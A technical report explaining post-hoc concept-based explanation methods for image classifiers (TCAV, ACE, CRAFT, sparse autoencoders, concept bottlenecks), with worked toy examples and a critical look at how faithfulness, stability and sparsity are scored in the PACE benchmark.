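# Evaluating post-hoc concept-based explanations of image classifiers

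## What is a post-hoc concept explanation?

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". It computes these scores through many steps of arithmetic on numbers that have no names. A post-hoc concept explanation restates the prediction in terms that people already use, for example by attributing a high "police van" score to the wheel and the police logo. "Post-hoc" means that the explanation is computed after the classifier has been trained, without changing it.

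The alternative is to build concepts into the classifier during training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that learn to predict named concepts, and then predict the class from those concepts. This approach requires training images with concept labels, which few datasets have, and it doesn't help explain classifiers already in use.

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), lists four uses of the word "concept": attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples, representative pieces of training images, and phrases from a text description of a class. For post-hoc work, it is enough to define a concept as a pattern in the network's internal numbers that should match something people recognise, such as a part, a colour or a texture. Many of the problems in this field come from assuming that the pattern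 matches without testing it.

### From image to activation to logits

Post-hoc concept methods divide the classifier into two stages at one of its layers. The first stage turns an image $x$ into an activation $h$, the vector of numbers that the layer produces. The second stage, $g$, turns $h$ into logits, the raw class scores that a final step converts into probabilities. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) uses this division to put nearly all the methods below into one notation. Explaining a prediction then involves finding concepts in $h$ and working out what $g$ does with them.

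The second job is easy if the cut comes just before the last layer, because in most image classifiers that layer is linear. The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum,

$$y_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ holds the class's weights and $b_k$ is a constant.

For example, suppose a toy classifier has two classes, "zebra" and "horse", and its activation has only two numbers, one for stripes and one for body shape. The weights are $(2, 1)$ for "zebra" and $(0, 2)$ for "horse", and the constants are zero. If a photograph's activation is $h = (3, 2)$, the zebra logit is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 8$ and the horse logit is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 = 4$. These logits give "zebra" a probability of about 98%.

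In this image, the concept scores, which measure how strongly each concept occurs, are 3 for stripes and 2 for body shape. The concept importances, which measure how much each concept counts towards the class, are 2 and 1 for "zebra". Multiplying each score by its importance explains the "zebra" score of 8, with stripes contributing 6 points and body shape 2. For "horse", stripes contribute nothing and body shape contributes all 4 points.

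In a real network, an activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single one represents stripes. Any evidence for stripes is spread over many of them. Most methods therefore represent a concept as a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector (CAV), and the concept score measures how far an activation extends along that direction. The CAV for stripes in the toy classifier is $(1, 0)$. Methods for real networks have to find the CAV, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

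### What a heatmap leaves out

Before concept-based explanations, the standard explanation of an image classifier was a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its influence on the class score. A heatmap shows where the evidence is in the image, but not what the classifier detected there.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The heatmap marks a region of the picture but doesn't show what it has to do with a shovel. The paper's concept method makes the mistake easier to understand by picking out two patterns at separate places in the image. One was dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and the other was ski pants, which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

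Heatmaps for different classes can also be nearly the same. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog, and the two look alike. In the toy classifier, a zebra's flank carries both the stripes and the outline of the body, so a heatmap might light up the flank for both "zebra" and "horse". The two classes differ in their weights, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, which a heatmap cannot show.

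In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found with 1,150 participants that the practical usefulness of heatmaps varied widely from one task to another.

### Concepts that people supply

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method that most later work extends or criticizes. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra". The user collects photographs of striped things, perhaps 30 from a search engine, and a second set of random photographs. The first stage of the network turns both sets into activations, and the user trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The CAV for stripes, $v$, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The user doesn't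 need the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of the network's classes.

Next comes importance. TCAV takes the directional derivative of the class logit along the CAV,

$$S_k(x) = \nabla g_k(h) \cdot v,$$

which is the rate at which the logit for class $k$ rises as the activation moves slightly towards "more stripes". This is a number for one image. The TCAV score for the whole class is the fraction of that class's images for which the number is positive:

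$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images}}.$$

In the toy classifier, the gradient of the zebra logit is $(2, 1)$ for every image. The derivative along the stripes direction $(1, 0)$ is therefore 2 for every zebra photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. For the horse logit, the derivative along stripes and the score are both 0. The derivative of the zebra logit along the body-shape direction is 1, which also gives a TCAV score of 1. Stripes affect the zebra logit twice as much as body shape, but the two scores are equal because TCAV uses only the sign of the derivative. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one could also use the derivative's size. At a linear last layer, every image has the same derivative, so the score can only be 0 or 1. At earlier layers, the gradient varies between images and the score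 is more informative.

A second weakness, more important for the rest of this report, is that any two sets of photographs will yield a CAV, even if they are chosen at random. The direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ represents no particular concept in the toy classifier, yet the zebra logit has a derivative of 2 along it and its TCAV score is 1, the maximum. Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs. They keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This filters out directions that change erratically between runs, but it cannot establish that a stable direction represents the concept the user had in mind.

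### Concepts that an algorithm finds

TCAV tests only the concepts that people choose. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may choose the wrong ones. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), uses an algorithm to propose the concepts instead. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, from coarse enough to capture whole objects to fine enough to capture textures. It enlarges each segment to full image size and passes it through the network to get an activation. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations, and drops segments that are far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and TCAV scores its importance.

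Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. ACE ranked the lettering on a police van as important and the asphalt under it as unimportant. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so the result is at least plausible. A person listing concepts to test for "basketball" might well have left jerseys out.

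A drawback of clustering is that it assigns each segment to exactly one concept. If the toy activation $(3, 2)$ were assigned to the nearer of two cluster centres, $(3, 0)$ for stripes and $(0, 2)$ for body shape, it would be assigned to stripes, and the explanation would omit body shape. Applying the second stage to $(3, 0)$ would then give logits of 6 and 0 instead of the classifier's 8 and 4.

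The later methods let concepts mix. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they all solve one problem under different constraints. Stack the activations of many images or patches as the rows of a matrix $A$. Then look for a matrix $S$ of concept scores and a matrix $P$, whose rows are the concept directions, such that

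$$A \approx SP,$$

with as small a squared error as possible.

| Method | Constraint | What one concept is |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (k-means clustering) | each row of $S$ holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros | the centre of a cluster |
| ICE and CRAFT (non-negative matrix factorisation) | no negative numbers in $S$ or $P$ | a part that can only be added |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes $S$ from $A$; few entries per row differ from zero | one entry of a large dictionary |

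Non-negative matrix factorisation rules out explanations in which one concept cancels another, so an activation becomes a sum of parts. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, built their method, ICE, on it. They apply the factorisation at the last layer that still keeps a grid of positions over the image, with one activation vector per position, so each concept comes with its own map of where it occurs. Writing $R$ for whatever the factorisation misses, $A = SP + R$. The network averages over positions and then applies its linear layer, which gives

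$$y_k = \bar{S} P w_k + \bar{R} w_k + b_k,$$

where the bars stand for averages over the positions in one image. The concept scores are $\bar{S}$ and the importances are $Pw_k$. What makes this formula attractive is the middle term, because it states exactly how much of the logit the concepts fail to account for.

An exact reconstruction does not determine which concepts the explanation should contain. In the toy classifier, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give scores of 3 and 2, zebra importances of 2 and 1, and a remainder of zero. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ also leave no remainder, produce no negative values, and give the correct value for both logits. With these directions, the scores are 1 and 2, the zebra importances are 2 and 3, and the contributions are 2 and 6. Pure stripes now contribute 2 points to "zebra" instead of 6, and the other 6 points come from something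 like "striped animal body".

CRAFT, from the paper with the astronaut, also uses non-negative factorisation but changes the input. It takes crops from images that the network assigned to the class, whether correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. Before factorising, it averages the activations over position, so that grass at the top and bottom of a picture counts as the same concept. For a new image, it keeps the directions fixed and solves for the non-negative scores that fit best. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the concept may separate into sub-concepts.

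Its measure of importance is different as well. CRAFT multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records how much the logit varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of that variance which would remain if the random multipliers $m$ of all the other concepts stayed fixed:

$$\text{Sobol}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(y_k \mid m_j,\ j \neq i)\right]}{\text{Var}(y_k)}.$$

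For the toy photograph, the zebra logit becomes $6m_1 + 2m_2$. Variance grows with the square of the coefficient, so the indices are $36/40 = 0.9$ for stripes and $4/40 = 0.1$ for body shape.

Sparse autoencoders are the most recent family to reach vision models. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z,$$

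where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function that keeps the entries of $z$ from going negative. Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while only a few entries of $z$ differ from zero. Each entry is a latent, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the concept's direction. The dictionary is large, from twice to more than a hundred times as long as the activation itself according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). It may have entries for grass and water and thousands of other things that stay at zero for the toy photograph, while "stripes" reads 3 and "body shape" reads 2. The appeal is scale, since an autoencoder trains in batches on the same machinery as any other network. But nobody can look through 100,000 latents by hand. The usual practice is to collect the samples that activate a latent most and ask a language model what they have in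 common.

By this point "importance" has acquired several meanings. Here they are side by side for "zebra" in the toy classifier:

| Quantity | Stripes | Body shape |
|---|---|---|
| Concept score in this image | 3 | 2 |
| Weight (ICE), equal here to the directional derivative | 2 | 1 |
| TCAV score over the class | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution, score times weight | 6 | 2 |
| Total Sobol index (CRAFT) for this image | 0.9 | 0.1 |

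All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things about the same two weights, and a reader shown only a bar chart labelled "importance" cannot tell which one it shows. Kůr and colleagues prove that when the path from concept scores to logit is linear, three common ways of computing a concept's contribution give identical answers: setting the concept to zero, adding it to an empty activation, and multiplying its score by the gradient. In the toy classifier, all three give 6 and 2. At earlier layers, where the second stage is nonlinear, the results can differ.

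### A new classifier on top of named concepts

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models borrow the idea of a concept layer and attach it to a network that stays frozen. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a bank of CAVs, one per named concept. They train each on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, usually from some other dataset that has the labels. If no such images exist, a model like CLIP, which maps texts and pictures into one shared space, can turn the word "stripes" directly into a vector. The concept score for CAV $c_i$ is the projection

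$$s_i = \frac{h \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2},$$

and a new linear classifier, trained to keep most of its weights near zero, predicts the class from the scores alone. Its weights are the concept importances. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists other ways to fill the bank, among them factorising the activations first and naming the directions afterwards.

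The new classifier makes this method different from everything above. In the toy example, a bank with stripes and body shape still gives the scores 3 and 2, but the weights $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ belonged to the old second stage, and training on the labels may produce different ones. If the bank holds only "stripes", the new model receives only the score 3 and cannot use body shape. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) therefore treats bottleneck models as replacements for the original network, not explanations of it. That seems right for the importances, but the concept scores still come from the original activations, so it is fair to ask whether they detect the concepts they are named after.

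When the concept bank does not capture enough information for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second predictor that works directly on $h$. This hybrid can recover the lost accuracy, but part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts.

Recent methods have started to combine these families. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained network's activations without labels, uses a multimodal language model to name and score them, and builds a post-hoc bottleneck from a selection of them.

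### Present, important, and rightly named

The explanation "This is a zebra because of its stripes" contains three claims: the network's activation for this image contains a concept labeled "stripes", that concept raises the zebra logit by a certain amount, and the label is correct. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

Researchers can check whether a concept is present in an activation by testing whether a simple classifier can read it accurately from that activation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* calls such accuracy necessary but not sufficient for a sound post-hoc interpretation, because a concept may be readable without anyone knowing how to change it on its own. The network may also not use a concept that is readable. In their 2023 framework paper, Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on a lawn, where grass helps to describe the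 activation but the network may not need it to recognise the dog. If the toy activation had a third number, 5 for grass, with a weight of 0 for both classes, grass would be the strongest concept in the image but would add nothing to either class's score.

A test of importance must therefore involve the second stage, for instance by removing the concept or rebuilding the logits from the concepts. Such a test uses only the vectors, so it cannot show whether the concepts' names are right. Suppose the first number in the toy activation responded to dry savannah grass, but somebody had labelled it "stripes" because zebra photographs score high on it. The explanation would be wrong, even though the arithmetic would still be $6 + 2 = 8$.

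This worry is realistic because the names always come from outside the classifier. In TCAV they come from the person who chose the photographs. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort images of stripes; the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties. The direction had picked up something real in the example pictures, but "CEO" is a loose name for it. With unsupervised methods, people name the concepts after the method has found them. CRAFT returned directions and crops for the astronaut picture, and "dirt" and "ski pants" are interpretations of the crops. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that somebody still has to label the concepts by hand and that the concepts may not be interpretable at all. In a bottleneck model the names are attached to the layer, which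 makes them look more reliable than they are. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that good class accuracy is no evidence for the names, since even random directions can support accurate predictions.

The three questions cannot all be settled by comparing an explanation with the right answer, because for real photographs no one has recorded the right answer. Datasets with concept labels, such as the CUB collection of bird pictures with its wing shapes and eye colours, record what people see in an image, not what a given network computed from it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that make a label true from the features that drive a model's output, and an explanation has to report the features that drive the output, even when the model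 relies on a spurious cue. In the basketball example, annotators would agree with an explanation that named the ball, but it could still be wrong about the network if the network relied on the jerseys.

The toy classifier avoids the problem only because its weights are written down and the meanings of its two numbers are defined in advance. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that researchers lack reliable true explanations to compare against for trained networks. They have to use indirect criteria instead, such as faithfulness to the classifier's computation, stability under changes that should not matter, and usefulness to people.

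## Which criteria should it meet, and how are they scored together?

Researchers who propose a concept method usually list desiderata, the properties a good explanation should have, and then score the method against them. Across three such lists, from 2019, 2024 and 2025, the criteria shift from how people interpret a concept towards what a program can compute from a vector.

### Three published lists

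Ghorbani and colleagues, who introduced ACE, found it hard to define a concept precisely, so they listed three criteria. A concept should be meaningful, so that an example of it makes sense on its own and different people interpret it similarly. A piece of striped hide makes sense on its own, but a single pixel does not. A concept should also be coherent, so its examples should look alike and differ from those of other concepts. Finally, it should be important, meaning that the correct prediction for images of the class depends on its presence. They offered the list as a starting point.

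They illustrate importance by saying that the object itself is necessary and the background colour is not. A person would classify images this way, but a network may not, as the basketball jerseys show.

*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) lists five criteria for explaining vision transformers, which are classifiers that split an image into square patches and compute an activation, or "embedding", for each patch. An explanation should be faithful, meaning it can recover the transformer's prediction, and stable, meaning it changes little when the image is perturbed. It should be sparse, with only a few concepts relevant to any one prediction, and parsimonious, with few concepts overall. It should also have a multi-level structure, explaining the whole dataset, each image and each patch. The paper's method is called PACE (ProbAbilistic Concept Explainers).

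*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses only two criteria, high faithfulness and low complexity. Its method, Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction, is a version of the non-negative factorisation used in ICE and CRAFT.

It helps to sort these criteria by what they relate, such as the explanation and the classifier. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) did something similar for the whole field. Its Predictive, Descriptive, Relevant framework separates how well a model fits its data, how well an interpretation describes the model, and how useful the interpretation is to a particular audience. A post-hoc explanation takes the model as given, so only the last two apply. The newer lists add criteria that concern the explanation alone.

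| What the criterion relates | ACE (2019) | PACE (2024) | FACE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and classifier | importance | faithfulness | faithfulness |
| Explanation and itself | none | stability, sparsity, multi-level structure, parsimony | low complexity |
| Explanation and reader | meaningfulness, coherency | none | none |

Both newer papers have empty cells in the bottom row because their formulas use only the vector of concept scores or importances, and neither paper tests whether people understand the result. Bhusal and colleagues list the missing user study among their limitations. Both papers do justify short explanations by the reader's needs. Wang and colleagues write that fewer concepts reduce the cognitive load on people, and Bhusal and colleagues say much the same about sparse explanations.

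Wang and colleagues left people out of the evaluation because earlier work, they argue, judged concepts by subjective human scores or limited measurements, with no consistent basis for comparing methods. That complaint is fair, but the five criteria they chose for PACE do not test whether the concepts have the right names. For the black-footed albatross, PACE returned three concepts, which the researchers named "Ocean Background", "Brown Feather" and "Long Wing" after looking at the five closest patches for each. Swapping these names would not have changed the score on any criterion. The criteria also do not test what happens to the prediction when a concept is removed.

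Some later work scores these criteria separately. *ConEx* (2026) has one set of metrics for the validity of the concept vectors and another for faithfulness. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), an audit of concept explanations for medical images, found that faithfulness varied from concept to concept. A single score for a whole concept vector doesn't show that variation. The paper also warns against trusting an explanation merely because people can understand it.

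Two lists may use the same word for different measurements, so a faithfulness score means very little without its definition. Bhusal and colleagues measure faithfulness by removing and adding concepts, while Wang and colleagues train a new classifier on the concept vectors. *Beyond Patches* (2025) also removes concepts, but it measures stability by recomputing the CAVs on ten subsets of the data, which is very different from perturbing an image. *TraNCE* (2025) combines accuracy and consistency into one "Faith" score, on the view that an imperfect explanation is acceptable if it is consistent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight versions of faithfulness and argues that the word leaves such choices open.

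### PACE's five definitions

For each image, PACE returns a concept vector $\theta$ with $K$ entries, one per concept. The entries are non-negative and add up to 1, so each one is roughly the concept's share of the image. These entries are concept scores, not concept importances.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that predicts the transformer's output class $\hat{y}$ from the concept vector:

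$$\hat{y} = \text{LR}(\theta).$$

The regression is fit on the training images. Its faithfulness score is the share of test images on which it agrees with the transformer, whether or not the transformer is right. The regression learns its own weights from scratch, whereas some other surrogates reuse the second stage of the original classifier. A high score therefore shows that the transformer's predicted class can be inferred from the concepts, but it does not show that the transformer used them.

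Stability compares the vector $\theta$ for an image with the vector $\theta'$ for a perturbed version of it:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert},$$

where the bars stand for ordinary (L2) length. Lower is better, and 0 means that the perturbation changed nothing.

Sparsity is the share of entries smaller than a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\text{number of entries with } |\theta_k| < \epsilon}{K}.$$

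The benchmark sets $\epsilon = 0.1/K$, where $K$ is the number of concepts. Multi-level structure is scored yes, no or partly, depending on whether the method supplies variables for the dataset, the image and the patch. Parsimony is measured by $K$, and lower is better.

Suppose a method with four concepts assigns the vector $(0.7, 0.25, 0.05, 0)$ to an image and $(0.6, 0.35, 0.05, 0)$ to a slightly cropped version of it. The difference is $(0.1, -0.1, 0, 0)$, which has a length of about 0.141. The first vector has a length of about 0.745, so the stability score is $0.141/0.745 \approx 0.19$.

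With a threshold of 0.1, two of the four entries in the first vector count as near zero, so sparsity is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.01, only the last entry counts, and sparsity falls to 0.25 even though the explanation is the same. PACE's own rule would put the threshold at $0.1/4 = 0.025$, which also gives 0.25.

### Sparsity, parsimony and the Gini index

The trouble with thresholds was familiar in signal processing long before anyone applied them to concepts. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six properties, which they explain by treating the entries of a vector as people's wealth:

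- Taking from a rich entry and giving to a poor one should lower sparsity ("Robin Hood").
- Multiplying every entry by the same number should make no difference ("Scaling").
- Adding the same amount to every entry should lower sparsity ("Rising Tide").
- Duplicating the whole population should make no difference ("Cloning").
- Making one entry enormously rich should raise sparsity ("Bill Gates").
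- Adding entries with nothing should raise sparsity ("Babies").

Counting the entries below a fixed threshold satisfies only "Babies". PACE's version improves on this by normalising the vector before counting and setting the threshold at a tenth of the average entry, so neither rescaling the vector nor duplicating every concept changes the score. But it still fails "Robin Hood". In the example above, moving some of the weight from the largest entry to the second largest made the vector more even, but its sparsity stayed at 0.25.

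Only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, satisfied all six. Bhusal and colleagues use it in FACE. Sort the $n$ values from smallest to largest as $c_{(1)}, \ldots, c_{(n)}$; then

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, c_{(i)}}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{(i)}}.$$

For $(0.7, 0.25, 0.05, 0)$, the sorted values are 0, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.7, with multipliers of $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3. The index is $(-0.05 + 0.25 + 2.1)/4 = 0.575$. It is 0.525 for the cropped image, so it reflects the shift without needing a threshold.

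PACE's sparsity also measures something different from FACE's Gini index. It uses concept scores to measure how few concepts occur in the image, whereas the Gini index uses concept importances to measure how few concepts count towards the class. If a photograph contains a dozen concepts but only one decides the prediction, its sparsity would be low by PACE's measure and high by FACE's.

A high Gini index means that an explanation is simple, but not necessarily informative. The maximum for $n$ concepts is $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.96 for the 25 concepts that Bhusal and colleagues use. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, FACE scored 0.947 with one network and 0.949 with another, while CRAFT scored 0.874 with both. A score of 0.949 is possible only if the top concept carries at least 85% of the total importance. Whether such an explanation is informative depends on that concept. For an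 image classified as "rabbit", an explanation based on the general look of a rabbit would score as well as one based on fur, although it is less informative.

The Gini index also depends on the number of concepts. Bhusal and colleagues found that it rose as they went from 5 concepts to 50, and took this as a sign that the concepts were becoming more selective. Some of the rise may occur only because the index's maximum possible value increases from 0.80 to 0.98 over that range. A method can also raise its score by adding concepts that are never important (the "Babies" property), even though this makes the explanation less parsimonious.

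Wang and colleagues use two examples to distinguish sparsity from parsimony. In the first, three images have the vectors $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$, and the fourth concept is the average of the other three. Each explanation is sparse, but the set of concepts is not parsimonious because the fourth is redundant. In the second, the vectors are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$. These explanations are not sparse, but no concept is redundant. The parsimony score is only the count $K$, so it doesn't measure redundancy, although redundancy is a reasonable concern.

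### How PACE finds its concepts

ViT-Base, the transformer in the PACE experiments, turns each image into 197 embeddings of 768 numbers each. PACE assumes that these embeddings form $K$ overlapping clouds in activation space, each a Gaussian, which is a bell-shaped distribution with a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that describes the cloud's width and shape. PACE treats each cloud as one concept, so its concepts are regions of activation space rather than directions like CAVs.

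The model is a story about how an image's embeddings might have come about:

1. Draw the image's mix of concepts, $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces vectors that add up to 1 and can favour those with few large entries.
2. For each patch, draw one concept, using $\theta$ as the probabilities.
3. Draw the patch's embedding from that concept's Gaussian. Patches that receive more attention in the transformer's last layer count for more, so a patch with an attention weight of 0.2 counts as a fifth of all the patches.
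4. Draw the transformer's predicted class from the average of the patches' concepts.
5. Draw a yes-or-no answer to whether two images are versions of the same picture, with "yes" more likely if their average concepts are similar.

PACE explains an image by inferring which concepts probably produced its embeddings. Exact inference is not feasible, so PACE alternates between approximate updates to each patch's concept probabilities and to the image's mix of concepts until both converge. During training, it also sets each Gaussian's mean and covariance to the weighted mean and covariance of the patches that belong to it. The Gaussians provide the dataset-level explanation, $\theta$ the image-level one, and each patch's concept probabilities the patch-level one.

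Training maximises a sum of three terms,

$$L = L_e + L_f + L_s.$$

$L_e$ rewards Gaussians that fit the embeddings. $L_s$ rewards similarity between the concepts of an image and those of its perturbed copy, compared with other images. $L_f$ rewards concepts that predict the transformer's output:

$$L_f \approx \eta_{\hat{y}} \cdot \bar{\phi} - \log \sum_n \exp(\eta_n \cdot \bar{\phi}),$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of the patches' concept probabilities and $\eta_n$ is a learned vector of weights for class $n$.

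This formula is the log-likelihood of a logistic regression from concepts to the predicted class, and the benchmark's faithfulness score is the accuracy of such a regression. PACE therefore trains on nearly the quantity that the benchmark measures. The same is true of stability, where the perturbations in training and testing follow the same published procedure. None of the five competing methods trains on either quantity.

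It can be reasonable to train a method towards a criterion. Bhusal and colleagues also do this in FACE, with a term that penalises differences between the classifier's predictions from the rebuilt activations and from the original ones, and they argue for it convincingly. A factorisation that only reconstructs activations favours whatever varies most, which need not be what decides the class, and a small reconstruction error can still change the logits a lot. But we should expect a method trained on a score to win on it, so the win is weaker evidence of its other qualities.

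### The benchmark of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested PACE on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. They built the synthetic dataset, Color, so that they would know its concepts, which are red, yellow, green and blue. They made each of its 2,000 images by enlarging a two-by-two-pixel grid on a black background, with gradual colour changes and some noise. One class contains red and yellow, and the other contains green and blue. The real datasets are Oxford Flower, with 102 kinds of flower, Stanford Cars, with 196 models of car, and CUB, with 200 species of bird.

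Of the five baselines, only CRAFT finds concepts, and the other four are heatmap methods. SHAP and LIME estimate the influence of parts of the input by altering them, Saliency uses the gradient of the class score, and AGI adds up gradients along a path towards images altered to make the network misclassify them. To compare them with PACE, Wang and colleagues treat their outputs as "quasi-concept" vectors with 768 entries, the length of an embedding.

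Higher is better for faithfulness and sparsity, lower for stability.

| Criterion and dataset | PACE | CRAFT | Saliency | AGI | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Color | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness, Flower | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Faithfulness, Cars | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Faithfulness, CUB | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
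| Stability, Color | 0.20 | 4.49 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 4.39 | 1.50 |
| Stability, Flower | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Stability, Cars | 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 1.83 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Stability, CUB | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Sparsity, Color | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Sparsity, Flower | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Sparsity, Cars | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
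| Sparsity, CUB | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Multi-level structure | full | partial | no | no | no | no |
| Number of concepts | 100 | 100 | 768 | 768 | 768 | 768 |

Averaged over the four datasets, PACE scored 0.72 for faithfulness, 0.11 for stability and 0.64 for sparsity. The best baseline averages were 0.64 for faithfulness and 0.43 for stability, both from Saliency, and 0.55 for sparsity, from LIME.

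PACE's lead in stability is large and holds on every dataset. Its lead in faithfulness comes mostly from Flower, since it ties with Saliency on Color and Cars. Its lead in average sparsity depends entirely on the synthetic images, because on the three real datasets LIME averages 0.54 and PACE 0.53.

A faithfulness of 0.50 on Cars means that the logistic regression predicts a different car from the transformer for half of the test images. Wang and colleagues call this score very high for 196 classes, and it is about a hundred times better than guessing. They kept the surrogate linear for simplicity and point out that a more complex one could replace it.

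The scores for CRAFT look wrong. On the real datasets its faithfulness is about chance level, even though its concepts come from factorising activations that determine the class. The test is probably at fault, because it fits a single logistic regression across all classes, while CRAFT learns separate concepts for each class, as Wang and colleagues note. The seventh entry in a concept vector may therefore stand for beaks in one class and branches in another, and a shared regression can do little with such vectors. In 2025, Bhusal and colleagues evaluated CRAFT class by class on a different network, by adding its concepts back to an empty activation, and it scored 0.93 out of 1 on ImageNet.

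The heatmap methods are also at a disadvantage on some criteria. Saliency could not score well on sparsity because gradients are almost never exactly zero. SHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so their vectors can differ between two runs on the same image. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 runs of SHAP and 10 of LIME, but the noise still affects each comparison between an image and its perturbed version.

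The last two rows record design choices more than results. Wang and colleagues set $K$ to 100 for both PACE and CRAFT, explaining that smaller values missed important concepts, larger values produced redundant ones, and earlier work had used similar settings. They kept 100 even for Color, which has four concepts by construction. For levels, their definition requires a mean and a covariance for every concept in the dataset, which are the parameters of a Gaussian mixture. A method that represents concepts as directions cannot fully satisfy this definition, however useful its overview of the dataset.

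### An explanation that repeats the label

PACE takes the transformer's predicted label as an input, and not only in training. In an appendix on inference, Wang and colleagues list what PACE receives for a new image: the learned Gaussians, the patch embeddings, the attention weights and the predicted label. The update for each patch contains the term

$$\frac{1}{J}\left(\eta_{\hat{y},k} - \sum_n p_n\, \eta_{n,k}\right),$$

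where $J$ is the number of patches and $p_n$ is the probability of class $n$ given the current concepts. This term raises the share of concept $k$ if its weight for the predicted class is above average. The benchmark then measures how well a logistic regression can recover that same label from the resulting vector.

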